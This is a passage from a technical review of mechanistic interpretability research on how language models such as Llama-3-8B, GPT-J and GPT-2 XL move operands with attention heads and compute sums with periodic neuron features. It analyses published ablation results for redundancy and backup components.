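Pythia and GPT-J needed a longer transfer period that started earlier. The best settings allowed transfer in layers 9 to 15 for Pythia and 9 to 16 for GPT-J, which overlaps with the attention layers Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-J. Even with these settings, faithfulness on A + B was only 62% for Pythia and 65% for GPT-J. So transfer does not happen in a brief burst in every model. Scale can't explain the difference, because all four models have between 6 and 8 billion parameters.

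The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Llama-3-8B's faithfulness on A + B was 85.4% with symbols but 100% with "The sum of A and B is". It was close to zero when the same addition appeared in a short story about cookies or in Python code, although the full model answered nearly all of those prompts correctly. Two layers of transfer to the last position are therefore not enough for some addition prompts.

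The two-layer window also applies only to the values of the operands. All the prompts in each average had the same operators, so the averaged state already encoded the task's form, such as A − B − C. This may explain a result that Mamidanna and colleagues leave open. In the full model, they cut the last position's attention to earlier tokens one layer at a time. Cutting layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every task, and cutting layer 16 reduced it on all but two. But cutting layer 13 also reduced performance on A − B − C, which the restricted model solves with no operand transfer in that layer. Layer 13 could be bringing in the minus signs, which the averages already supplied in the restricted model.

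*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) gives independent evidence that transfer in Llama-3-8B ends at layer 16. Yan tested sums of two numbers up to 999. With layers numbered from 0 (Yan counts from 1), accuracy fell to about zero when Yan switched off attention from layer 16 onwards, but stayed at 99.9% or more when the cut started at layer 17. Yan also copied the last position's state from one problem into another. The model always gave the first problem's answer when the state was copied after layer 16, and never when it was copied earlier.

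### Five heads out of 64

Layers 15 and 16 have 32 heads each. Mamidanna and colleagues removed these heads from the full Llama-3-8B one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal reduced accuracy least. After 59 of the 64 were removed, the model still answered 98.8% of the A + B + C prompts correctly, compared with 95.5% for the restricted model. For A + B − C, accuracy was 98.6% after 58 removals.

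Removing the 59 heads does not show that they are redundant, because the five most important heads were present throughout and any backup would have had nothing to replace. As with the early BERT experiments, the result would look the same if the 59 heads had nothing to do with the task. Testing whether they are backups requires removing the important heads and keeping the 59.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) ran most of that experiment. They worked out the role of each of the five heads by zeroing head outputs at the last position on 99 A + B + C prompts that Llama-3-8B gets right. Head 16.21 (layer 16, head 21) carries A. Zeroing it alone lowered accuracy from 100% to 19.2%, with all 59 of the supposedly redundant heads still in place. Head 15.13 carries B, and zeroing it lowered accuracy to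 37.4%. The other heads therefore can't do much to replace either one.

These two heads are also highly specialised. Stopping 16.21 from attending to A lowered accuracy to 10.1%, while stopping it from attending to B or C had no effect. When Khan and colleagues replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt that had a different A, the model gave the answer for the new A on 98% of prompts.

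The backup heads for the third operand, C, are among the five surviving heads. Head 15.3 is the main carrier of C, and heads 15.31 and 16.1 also carry it.

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15.31 | 98.0% |
| 15.3 | 74.7% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41.4% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12.1% |

Zeroing head 15.3 alone lowers accuracy by 25.3 points, and zeroing head 15.31 alone lowers it by 2.0. Zeroing both lowers it by 58.6 points, an interaction of +31.3 points beyond the sum of the separate drops. Zeroing head 16.1 alone has no effect on accuracy, but it lowers accuracy by another 29.3 points when the other two are already zeroed. With all three zeroed and the other 59 heads intact, the model gets only 12.1% right.

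These figures are accuracies, though, so three heads whose effects add could produce a similar table. Khan and colleagues also measured effects in logits, which avoids this problem. They replaced the output of head 15.31 with its output from a prompt with a different C, and measured how much this favoured the answer for that C. The gain was 0.221 in the full model and 0.762 with head 15.3 suppressed. If the head's contribution added to the others, the two gains would be the same.

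Removing head 15.3 doesn't change the output of head 15.31, because the two are in the same layer and read the same input. The later layers must be responding more strongly to its unchanged output, perhaps because they no longer receive a competing signal from 15.3. Head 16.1 is in the next layer, so its own output could also change.

The order in which heads are removed one by one is a poor measure of their importance. In the full model, head 15.3 was removed last and 16.21 second to last, although removing 16.21 alone does far more damage than removing 15.3 alone. By then accuracy was only 6.6%, so further removals could not lower it much. The procedure also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, since it never restores a head it has removed.

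### A readable answer that the model can do without

The ten components of Khan and colleagues' circuit are the five heads, the MLPs in layers 20, 29 and 31, and two late attention heads, 26.3 and 28.18. They knew that four of the last five were dispensable, but kept them to test whether AI agents that run their own experiments can tell a component that affects the answer from one whose output merely resembles it.

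The resemblance shows up in the logit lens, which Hanna and colleagues used to find which years each component favours. The correct answer was among the top five candidates in MLP 31's output on 56.6% of prompts, but zeroing this layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.0%. For MLP 29, the answer was in the top five on 39.4% of prompts, and zeroing the layer did not change accuracy. MLP 20 mattered most of the three, although the answer was least readable in its output. The answer was in its top five on only 5.1% of prompts, but zeroing it lowered accuracy to 73.7%.

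Removing MLP 31 may have little effect because it raises the answer's logit by 15.7 on average but also raises the logits of A, B and C and their pairwise sums by 14.5 to 15.1. Most of its contribution therefore cancels out in the logit difference between the answer and these alternatives. MLP 29 is harder to explain, because it raises the answer's logit by 8.4 and leaves those of the operands and pairwise sums near zero. The answer's lead might be large enough to survive the loss of this layer, or later layers might compensate. Khan and colleagues call both layers "causally redundant", but removing one layer at a time shows only that the model can do without that layer.

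The late heads were just as misleading. Head 28.18 ranked the answer in its top three tokens on 45.5% of prompts, but it attended mostly to the start-of-text token, and removing the head left accuracy at 100%. Human raters judged that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a readable signal for a cause.

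Classifiers can also read information from the last position at earlier layers than those the model depends on for transfer. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained classifiers to recover the sum from the last position's state in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8, increased sharply near layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19. Some information about the operands must therefore arrive well before layer 15. Mamidanna and colleagues erased any such early information in the base model, and performance on A + B + C barely fell, so the model probably doesn't rely on it.

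An attention head can carry a number that the logit lens doesn't show, in a form that later MLPs can use but the output matrix can't decode. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds each operand as the top token after some attention layer on 45% to 49% of arithmetic queries, usually without the other operand, and suggests that a model may need to attend to only one of them. But the sum depends on both, so the lens may be missing the other one. Khan and colleagues' ablations show that Llama-3-8B needs separate heads for A and B.

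### Copying a number from written working

Copying a number also requires moving it to the last position, but involves only one number and no addition. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied this copying in three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models write out their working and then give a final answer after a delimiter, mostly by copying the last number in the working. When Liu added a sentence with a wrong answer to the end of correct working, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B repeated the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma-2-2B copied much more selectively.

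Liu ranked each model's heads by how much they attended to the correct answer in the working, then ablated the highest-ranked ones. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Total heads | Top 5 zeroed | Worst single head zeroed | Top heads mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | −20 | 0 | −6.5 at most |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | −4.9 | −19.4 | −52 (20 heads) |
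| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 0 | 0 | −33.5 (20 heads) |

Liu describes Llama as localised, Gemma as having one dominant head that the model can compensate for, and Qwen as distributed. Removing five specific heads from Llama lowered its score by 20 points, while removing random sets of five did not lower it. These five heads also seem to be specialised for copying. Of the 21 wrong answers after their removal, 14 were two or three times the correct number, so the model appeared to be recalculating badly.

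But the profiles depend heavily on the type of ablation. Llama loses the most when the top five heads are zeroed and the least when top heads are mean-ablated. Part of the damage from zeroing probably comes from losing the heads' average output. The mean-ablation figures aren't fully comparable across models, since 20 heads are about 10% of Gemma's total and 6% of Qwen's.

Gemma's dominant head, 14.4, raises the same problem. Zeroing it lowers performance by 19.4 points, but mean ablation lowers it by only 0.5. This gap is weak evidence of compensation, because a backup that supplied the missing number should help after either kind of ablation. A simpler explanation is that the model depends on the head's average output and little on what varies from prompt to prompt. The head isn't among the five that attend most to the answer, so attention was a poor indicator of importance here too, as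 in Xu's study of the year task.

In Qwen, accuracy fell slowly as Liu zeroed more heads, from 99.5% to 85.5% after 14, then dropped to 67.5% with the fifteenth. The sudden drop could mean that the last backups were gone, or just that the model could no longer tolerate losing another head. Liu says accuracy halved at 17 heads, although the results table shows 56.5% at 17 and 46.0% at 18.

Qwen may also be less distributed than these figures suggest. In a separate test, Liu shuffled the steps of the working, which lowered accuracy to 69.3%, then restored heads from the unshuffled run. Restoring the best 20 heads raised accuracy to 88.0%, but restoring head 0.8 alone raised it to 81.3%, almost two-thirds of the gain. Only six of those 20 heads were also among the top 20 by attention, so many of the heads removed in the zeroing experiment may matter little.

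If Liu's labels are right, the families rank differently here than on number comparison, where Bhardia and colleagues described Qwen as localised and Llama and Gemma as distributed. The two studies used different kinds of intervention and mostly different model sizes, which could explain some of the reversal. But Llama 3 8B varies between tasks even at a fixed size. Bhardia and colleagues classed its instruction-tuned version as distributed on comparison, while the base model needs only a few heads in layers 15 and 16 to carry three operands. A family doesn't seem to be localised or distributed in general.

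Larger models are less likely to copy a wrong number. Qwen2.5-7B did so 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on how the wrong number was chosen. Liu ran the head ablations only on the three small models, so the lower rate could come from the copying heads or from other components that override them.

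## How the sum is computed by overlapping neurons and periodic features

Once attention heads have brought 27 and 15 to the last position, the MLP layers there compute the sum, 42. Researchers describe this step in two ways. In one, a few thousand neurons each respond to some pattern in the problem and slightly raise the logits of many candidate answers. In the other, the model represents each number as a position on several circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Many neurons favour the right answer at once, and different circles hold some of the same information, but this overlap isn't necessarily redundancy.

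### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-3-8B on two-operand problems such as "226 − 68 =", and reported similar results for Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. By patching in activations from unrelated problems, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, with a faithfulness of 0.96. A classifier could not read the answer from the last position until layer 16, so they searched the later MLPs for the neurons that produce it.

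They patched each neuron separately and ranked the neurons by effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. As with the 59 attention heads that Mamidanna and colleagues removed, this doesn't show that the ablated neurons are redundant.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each top neuron fires for every pair of operands. Many of the plots show a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about 30 other numbers. Neurons that respond to only one operand, such as those that fire when it is even, often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the logits of answers. Nikankin and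 colleagues call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

To sort the neurons by rule, Nikankin and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation on each problem by how much its output raises the right answer's logit, and listed the problems with the highest products. The neuron counted as an example of a rule if the overlap between this list and the problems that fit the rule exceeded 0.6. This procedure classified 91% of the top neurons, some under several rules. But people chose the list of rules, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's own categories may be different.

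They then zeroed all the neurons of one type and tested problems that fit the rule and problems that don't. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and usually fell more on the problems that fit the rule. They give two reasons why it didn't fall further. Many neurons don't respond to some of the problems they should, and every problem also activates heuristics of other types, which still support the right answer.

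The second reason requires only that neurons contribute in parallel, not that any of them are redundant. Consistent with this, accuracy fell much further when Nikankin and colleagues zeroed neurons of every type that matched a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. To test for redundancy as well, they would have to zero two types separately and together and compare the logit differences.

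Having more matching neurons doesn't make an answer more reliable. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

### Numbers as positions on circles

The second description starts from the observation that a model's activations repeat at regular intervals as a number increases. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers, each up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They converted each late layer's output into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 and used a Fourier transform to split these logits into waves. A wave's period is the distance between its peaks, so a wave with a period of 2 can raise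 the logits of all even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can raise those of all numbers with the same last digit. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves raised the logits of all numbers near the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar periods in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without any fine-tuning. They model the activation for a number $a$ as

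$$h(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}$$

where the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that they fit to the data. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first term places it on a line. A circle combined with a line is a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

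Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix, since a good fit alone wouldn't prove that they do. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand, then replaced the activation at that operand with the fitted helix for the original operand. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

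On a circle with period $T$, a number $a$ has the angle $2\pi a/T$. Adding the angles of $a$ and $b$ gives the angle of $a + b$, much as moving a clock's hand forward four hours from 3 brings it to 7. This is called the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands' helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

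*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* fails to isolate the step that combines the two operands' helices. It hypothesises that this step uses identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but it observes only the step's inputs and outputs. It also suggests that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. Patching in the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models tested, which could mean that Llama relies more on other methods.

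### The same neurons add months, weekdays and hours

Llama-3.1-8B also uses its periodic features for questions that don't look like arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that when the model is asked which month is four months after October, it first computes 10 + 4 = 14 with its ordinary base-10 mechanism and then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating around a circle of 12 months. When the experimenters copied part of the residual stream from month questions into addition prompts, the model output the unconverted sum more than 60% of the time. The conversion seems to be the hard part, since the model answered month questions correctly every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was larger.

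Much of the addition happens in MLP 18. The study identified 28 of its neurons, 0.2% of the layer, whose outputs lie largely in the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. Their activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and neurons with different periods write in perpendicular directions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

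| Task | Intact model | Rest of MLP 18 zeroed | The 28 neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, operands 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |

Zeroing the 28 neurons does great damage even though the rest of the layer and all later layers are intact, so the model has no complete backup for them. The neurons specialise in addition, but different kinds of quantity, such as months and plain numbers, share them. This removes a possible source of redundancy, since if each kind had its own adder, one might be able to replace the other.

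Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found the same kind of sharing in a far smaller model. They trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after division by 59. Some of its problems contain numbers, while others use letters that stand for numbers given earlier in the prompt. Attention looks up the letters' values, and the single MLP then gets almost the same input in both cases. When they ran the part of the network that does the adding on its own, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of number pairs. They analysed the mechanism in one training run.

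### Remainders that overlap

Suppose the answer to a sum is 95. Its remainder is 1 after division by 2 and 0 after division by 5. Only a last digit of 5 fits both, so these two remainders determine the remainder after division by 10. The circle of period 10 therefore adds no information to the circles of periods 2 and 5. It does contain all the information in both, since a number that ends in 5 is odd and divisible by 5. Similarly, the circle of period 100 contains all the information in the other five circles.

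A model that had lost one circle could in principle recover the missing remainder from the others. Suppose instead that it just adds up the circles' contributions to the logits, and that each circle contributes a cosine wave of height 1 that peaks at 95. A wrong answer at distance $d$ from 95 then gets $1 - \cos(2\pi d/T)$ less than 95 does from the circle of period $T$. The table shows this gap on each circle for four wrong answers.

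| Period | 96 | 97 | 100 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Total | 2.94 | 2.73 | 5.24 | 2.88 |

Without the circle of period 10, 95 still has the highest score, but its lead falls to 2.75 over 96, 2.04 over 97 and 3.24 over 100. The circles aren't redundant in this toy model, though. The lead over any other number is a sum of separate terms, so removing two circles reduces it by exactly the sum of their individual effects, and the interaction is zero. This holds even for circles that contain the same information. The circle of period 100 distinguishes 95 from 96 in principle, but it contributes only 0.002 to the lead over 96.

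All six waves repeat after 100 numbers, so they can't distinguish 95 from 195. Telling them apart requires something else, such as the linear part of the helix. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have some trouble with this distinction. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* copied the sum from a month question into an addition prompt, the model sometimes output the sum plus 100.

Only an intervention can show whether a real model uses the overlap. In month questions, the study zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, one of which signals an odd sum and the other an even sum. This shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The period-10 neurons were intact, and their circle also distinguishes odd from even, but the model didn't fully recover the parity from them. This matches the table's prediction, because removing period 2 reduces the lead over 96 from 2.94 to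 0.94 but doesn't change the lead over 97.

The result is consistent with partial compensation, but this would have to come from later layers. The other 26 neurons are in the same layer as the two parity neurons and receive the same input, so their outputs can't change when those two are missing. A full test would zero the neurons of period 10, then those of periods 2 and 5, then all of them, and measure the lead over the same rival each time. A positive interaction would suggest that the model can use either source for the last digit.

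### Rough size and exact last digit

Zhou and colleagues came closer to this design in an experiment on broad bands of waves in fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. They filtered either the short waves or the long waves out of the outputs of all attention layers, all MLP layers, or both. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and its last column gives the interactions calculated from their figures.

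| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 21.4 | 1.6 | 72.7 | +49.6 |
| Long | 0.6 | 63.9 | 93.8 | +29.3 |

The paper concludes from the single removals that the MLPs matter little for the short waves and attention matters little for the long ones. The joint removals complicate this conclusion. Removing the short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by 1.6 points in the intact model, but by 51.3 points when attention's short waves are already missing. The MLPs' short waves therefore appear to back up attention's. Few other arithmetic studies have removed two sources both separately and together.

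However, effects that add can also produce such a pattern in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also report a positive interaction in the loss, the penalty that a model minimises in training. But the loss barely changes while the right answer's logit is far above the others, and it rises steeply once that lead is gone. Two effects that add in logits will therefore also produce a positive interaction in the loss. Logit differences for the same four conditions would show whether the effects add.

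Neither long nor short waves can replace the other, because the model needs both to get the exact answer. Without the MLPs' long waves, it made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without attention's short waves, its answers were usually wrong by less than 6. Removing the long waves everywhere lowers accuracy by 93.8 points, and removing the short waves everywhere lowers it by 72.7. Zhou and colleagues don't report removing both at once, but that can't lower accuracy by more than 99.7 points, the model's whole accuracy, so the interaction is at most −66.7 points.

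Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, splits the work in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to the nineties, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

These parallel pathways divide the work between them, though people sometimes take such pathways as a sign of redundancy. Without the last digit, the answer could be any number close to 95, and without the estimate, it could be 5, 15, 25 and so on. Redundancy would require a second source for the last digit or for the estimate. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes parallel mechanisms that complement one another from those that duplicate one another. It argues that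 language models have plenty of both, and that a task often doesn't depend on any single group of mechanisms. The two pathways in Haiku complement each other, so they don't support the stronger claim that a model could do without either one.

### Why one frequency is not enough

Small networks that researchers train only on modular addition make it possible to work out what extra circles are for. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. It uses circles too, but each wave has a frequency $k$, the number of times it repeats between 0 and 113. The network settled on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to

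$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\Big).$$

The right answer scores 1. A wrong answer that is off by $d$ scores $\cos(2\pi kd/113)$, which depends only on the remainder of $kd$ after division by 113. Since 113 is prime, $kd$ takes every remainder from 1 to 112 as $d$ does. Some wrong answer therefore always has a remainder of 1, and it scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$. The right answer leads it by only

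$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{113} = 2\sin^2\frac{\pi}{113} \approx 0.0015.$$

Changing the frequency changes which wrong answers score closest to the right one, but not the margin between them. For $k = 14$ the closest wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113. For $k = 41$ they are 11 away, since 41 × 11 = 451, which is one less than 4 × 113. A network with one frequency could increase the margin by making its wave larger, but this would also increase any noise that scales with the wave.

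Adding frequencies works much better, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one wave usually scores clearly lower on another. If the network's five frequencies have equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 away from the right one, and the margin is 2.41. Dividing the five waves by 5 to keep their total height at 1 reduces the margin to 0.48, which is still more than 300 times the margin with one frequency. The weights in the real network are similar in size but not exactly equal.

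The extra frequencies also give some protection against damage. When all five have equal weights, removing any one still leaves the right answer ahead by between 0.76 and 1.46. A network could therefore end up with several frequencies because they add precision or because they provide redundancy, and counting them isn't enough to tell which.

Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies from the trained network raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. But they removed the waves from the final logits, which no later layer reads, so nothing in the network could respond. Removing two frequencies this way must change the correct answer's lead over any fixed wrong answer by the sum of their separate effects. A test for backups would have to remove frequencies before the MLP, one at a time and in pairs.

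No particular frequency seems essential to the method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reproduced the result for addition modulo 113 and found that networks learn different representations in different training runs. A trained network can still depend heavily on the frequencies it learned.

Short waves help GPT-2 XL with ordinary addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on their sums without first training it on text, it developed only long waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the pretrained model they fine-tuned. Its answers were often off by one, as expected, because long waves give neighbouring numbers almost the same score.

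### The same method in more or fewer neurons

The number of frequencies doesn't determine how many neurons a network uses for them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks without attention to add modulo 31. To measure how widely a layer spreads the work, they calculated an effective number of neurons,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

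where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. This equals the number of neurons if all the weights are the same size, and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight.

With ordinary training, a layer of 256 neurons had an effective number of neurons of about 154, and about 84 were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues changed the training so that every neuron received an equally large learning signal, the effective number rose to about 254, although the network still used the same periodic method. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

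They also varied the width of the layer. With 2,048 neurons, ordinary training gave an effective number of 332, while the modified training gave 2,046. Under ordinary training, an eightfold increase in width roughly doubled the number of neurons in use, so their share of the layer fell from 60% to 16%. This directly tests how size affects an arithmetic circuit, but only on a toy task and in one layer. Applying the result to language models would be risky, because it depends strongly on the training method and because language models have many other uses for their neurons.

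The networks that spread the work across more neurons were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. This robustness doesn't require backups, because each neuron in such a network supplies a smaller part of the total. The more concentrated networks, however, learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by using previously unused neurons. These neurons were spare capacity rather than backup components, because they took over a function only after further training.

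### How far the two descriptions agree

Individual neurons often fit both the heuristic and the periodic description. A neuron that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic and also has a period of 10. One that fires for results between 150 and 180 looks less periodic, but adding waves with long periods produces a broad bump like this. Both studies also found that few neurons matter. GPT-J still got 80% of prompts right after Kantamneni and Tegmark mean-ablated 99% of its neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues kept 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers of Llama-3-8B.

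The accounts disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues see an unordered collection of rules, of which periodic features are only a part. The Clock needs more organisation, because the neurons for each period must together produce the right angle. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B appear to have this organisation. For the question of what time is four hours after 18:00, *Arithmetic in the Wild* plotted the output of each period-5 neuron as an arrow on the circle. The arrows point in different directions, but their sum points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The same holds for periods 2, 10 and 20, with their own remainders.

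Periodic features don't fully explain how these models compute the sum. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with periodic approximations, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the answer with the circles in layer 18 required enlarging them to ten times their normal size, so later layers may also rely on other information. The unexplained part could be non-periodic heuristics, or periodic features that these methods describe poorly.

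Zeroing one type of heuristic doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because a periodic neuron also has problems on which it fires most and whose answers depend on it most, but the kinds of errors that result would be more informative. If the neurons of one period work as a group, removing the group should leave the answer's other remainders mostly correct, even on problems where those neurons fire weakly. If each neuron is a separate rule, removing it should cause errors mainly on problems that match its rule. Zhou and colleagues found that errors after filtering kept either the last digit or the rough size, which suggests that groups exist in fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. The parity errors in Llama-3.1-8B also suggest groups, but they come from only two neurons. Repeating the parity test for each of the other five periods, with the errors sorted by remainder, would show whether the neurons of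 every period work as a group.

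## Specialisation by digit, operation and input format

A neuron that fires when a sum is even affects only the last digit of the answer, and one that fires for results between 900 and 999 mostly affects the first. Neurons might therefore specialise by digit. They might also specialise by operation, with different neurons for addition and subtraction, or by input format, with different neurons for "27 + 15" and "twenty-seven plus fifteen".

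### Neurons for units, tens and hundreds

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that specialise by digit in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2 7B. These models treat a three-digit number as one token, so tokenisation doesn't force them to work digit by digit. The problems involved adding or subtracting three-digit numbers without carrying.

They grouped 1,000 problems by the two digits in one position. For the units, 347 + 231 belongs with every other problem whose units are 7 and 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score,

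$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of problems with digit pair $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those problems, and $\mu$ is its mean on all problems. The digit pair accounts for a fraction $F/(1+F)$ of the neuron's variance, so a score of 1 means half.

The circuit for a digit position consists of all neurons whose Fisher score is above a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers belonged to one of the three addition circuits. Nikankin and colleagues kept only 1.5%, but they ranked neurons by their effect, while a Fisher score measures only how closely a neuron's activation tracks the digits.

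At thresholds of 0.7 or more, the three circuits overlapped by less than 2%. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because the score limits the overlap. The digits in different positions vary independently, so the fractions of a neuron's variance they account for can't add up to more than 1, apart from sampling error. No neuron can therefore qualify for two positions at a threshold of 1, and one could do so at 0.7 only if two digit pairs together accounted for at least 82% of its variance. Baeumel and colleagues also used lower thresholds, 0.6 and 0.5, when they tested the units and tens circuits for addition in this model.

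Those tests are better evidence. Each one replaced a circuit's activations at the last position with those from another problem. If the original problem is 123 + 456 = 579 and the other is 123 + 562 = 685, replacing the activations of the units neurons should change the answer to 575. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended in 200 additions. The figures in brackets, calculated from the test results, show the share of the original answer's lost probability that went to the intended answer.

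| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% (39%) | 33% (40%) | 68.5% (59%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% (63%) | 15% (62%) | 33.5% (72%) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% (32%) | 54% (51%) | 51.5% (48%) |

In every case, the intended answer gained more probability than any other combination of digits from the two problems. Baeumel and colleagues don't compare the circuits with random sets of neurons, but the circuits act as controls for one another, because a general disturbance would not change the units digit in one test and the hundreds digit in another.

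The separation is far from complete, though. When the units neurons in Llama 3 8B were replaced, the original answer lost 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31, and the answer with both the units and the tens changed gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that mixing the two answers' digits could not produce.

The intervention changed the answer as intended about half as often in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B model, but a larger share of the probability lost by the original answer went to the intended one. The same holds for subtraction. The 70B model's neurons could be more narrowly specialised, but a smaller disturbance may simply cause fewer side effects. It would help to compare the two models at the same loss of probability for the original answer, much as Gupta and colleagues compared models at the same direct damage.

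The lower success rate is just as ambiguous. Other neurons in the 70B model might still be supplying the original digit, or the search might have missed more of the relevant ones. The experimenters replaced neurons in layers 15 to 24 of 32 in the 8B model and layers 39 to 56 of 80 in the 70B model, which left seven later layers untouched in the 8B model and 23 in the 70B model. They also chose the threshold that worked best for each circuit, so the threshold sometimes differs between the two models.

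Carrying seems to depend on something outside these circuits. Baeumel and colleagues took the activations for the units digit from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. This raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582, so the swap usually changed the units digit without adding the carry to the tens.

They also conclude that addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons in Llama 3 8B. On average, the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer for the two operations overlapped by 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. These overlaps are still far above chance, since two random sets of 100 from a layer's 14,336 neurons would overlap by about 0.7%.

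The overlap counts also seem to be wrong. In layer 15, the lists for the tens digit share two neurons whether they are supposed to contain the top 50 or the top 1,000, although two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70. Some lists were probably much shorter than stated, in which case the operations overlap more than reported.

### Arithmetic and language circuits

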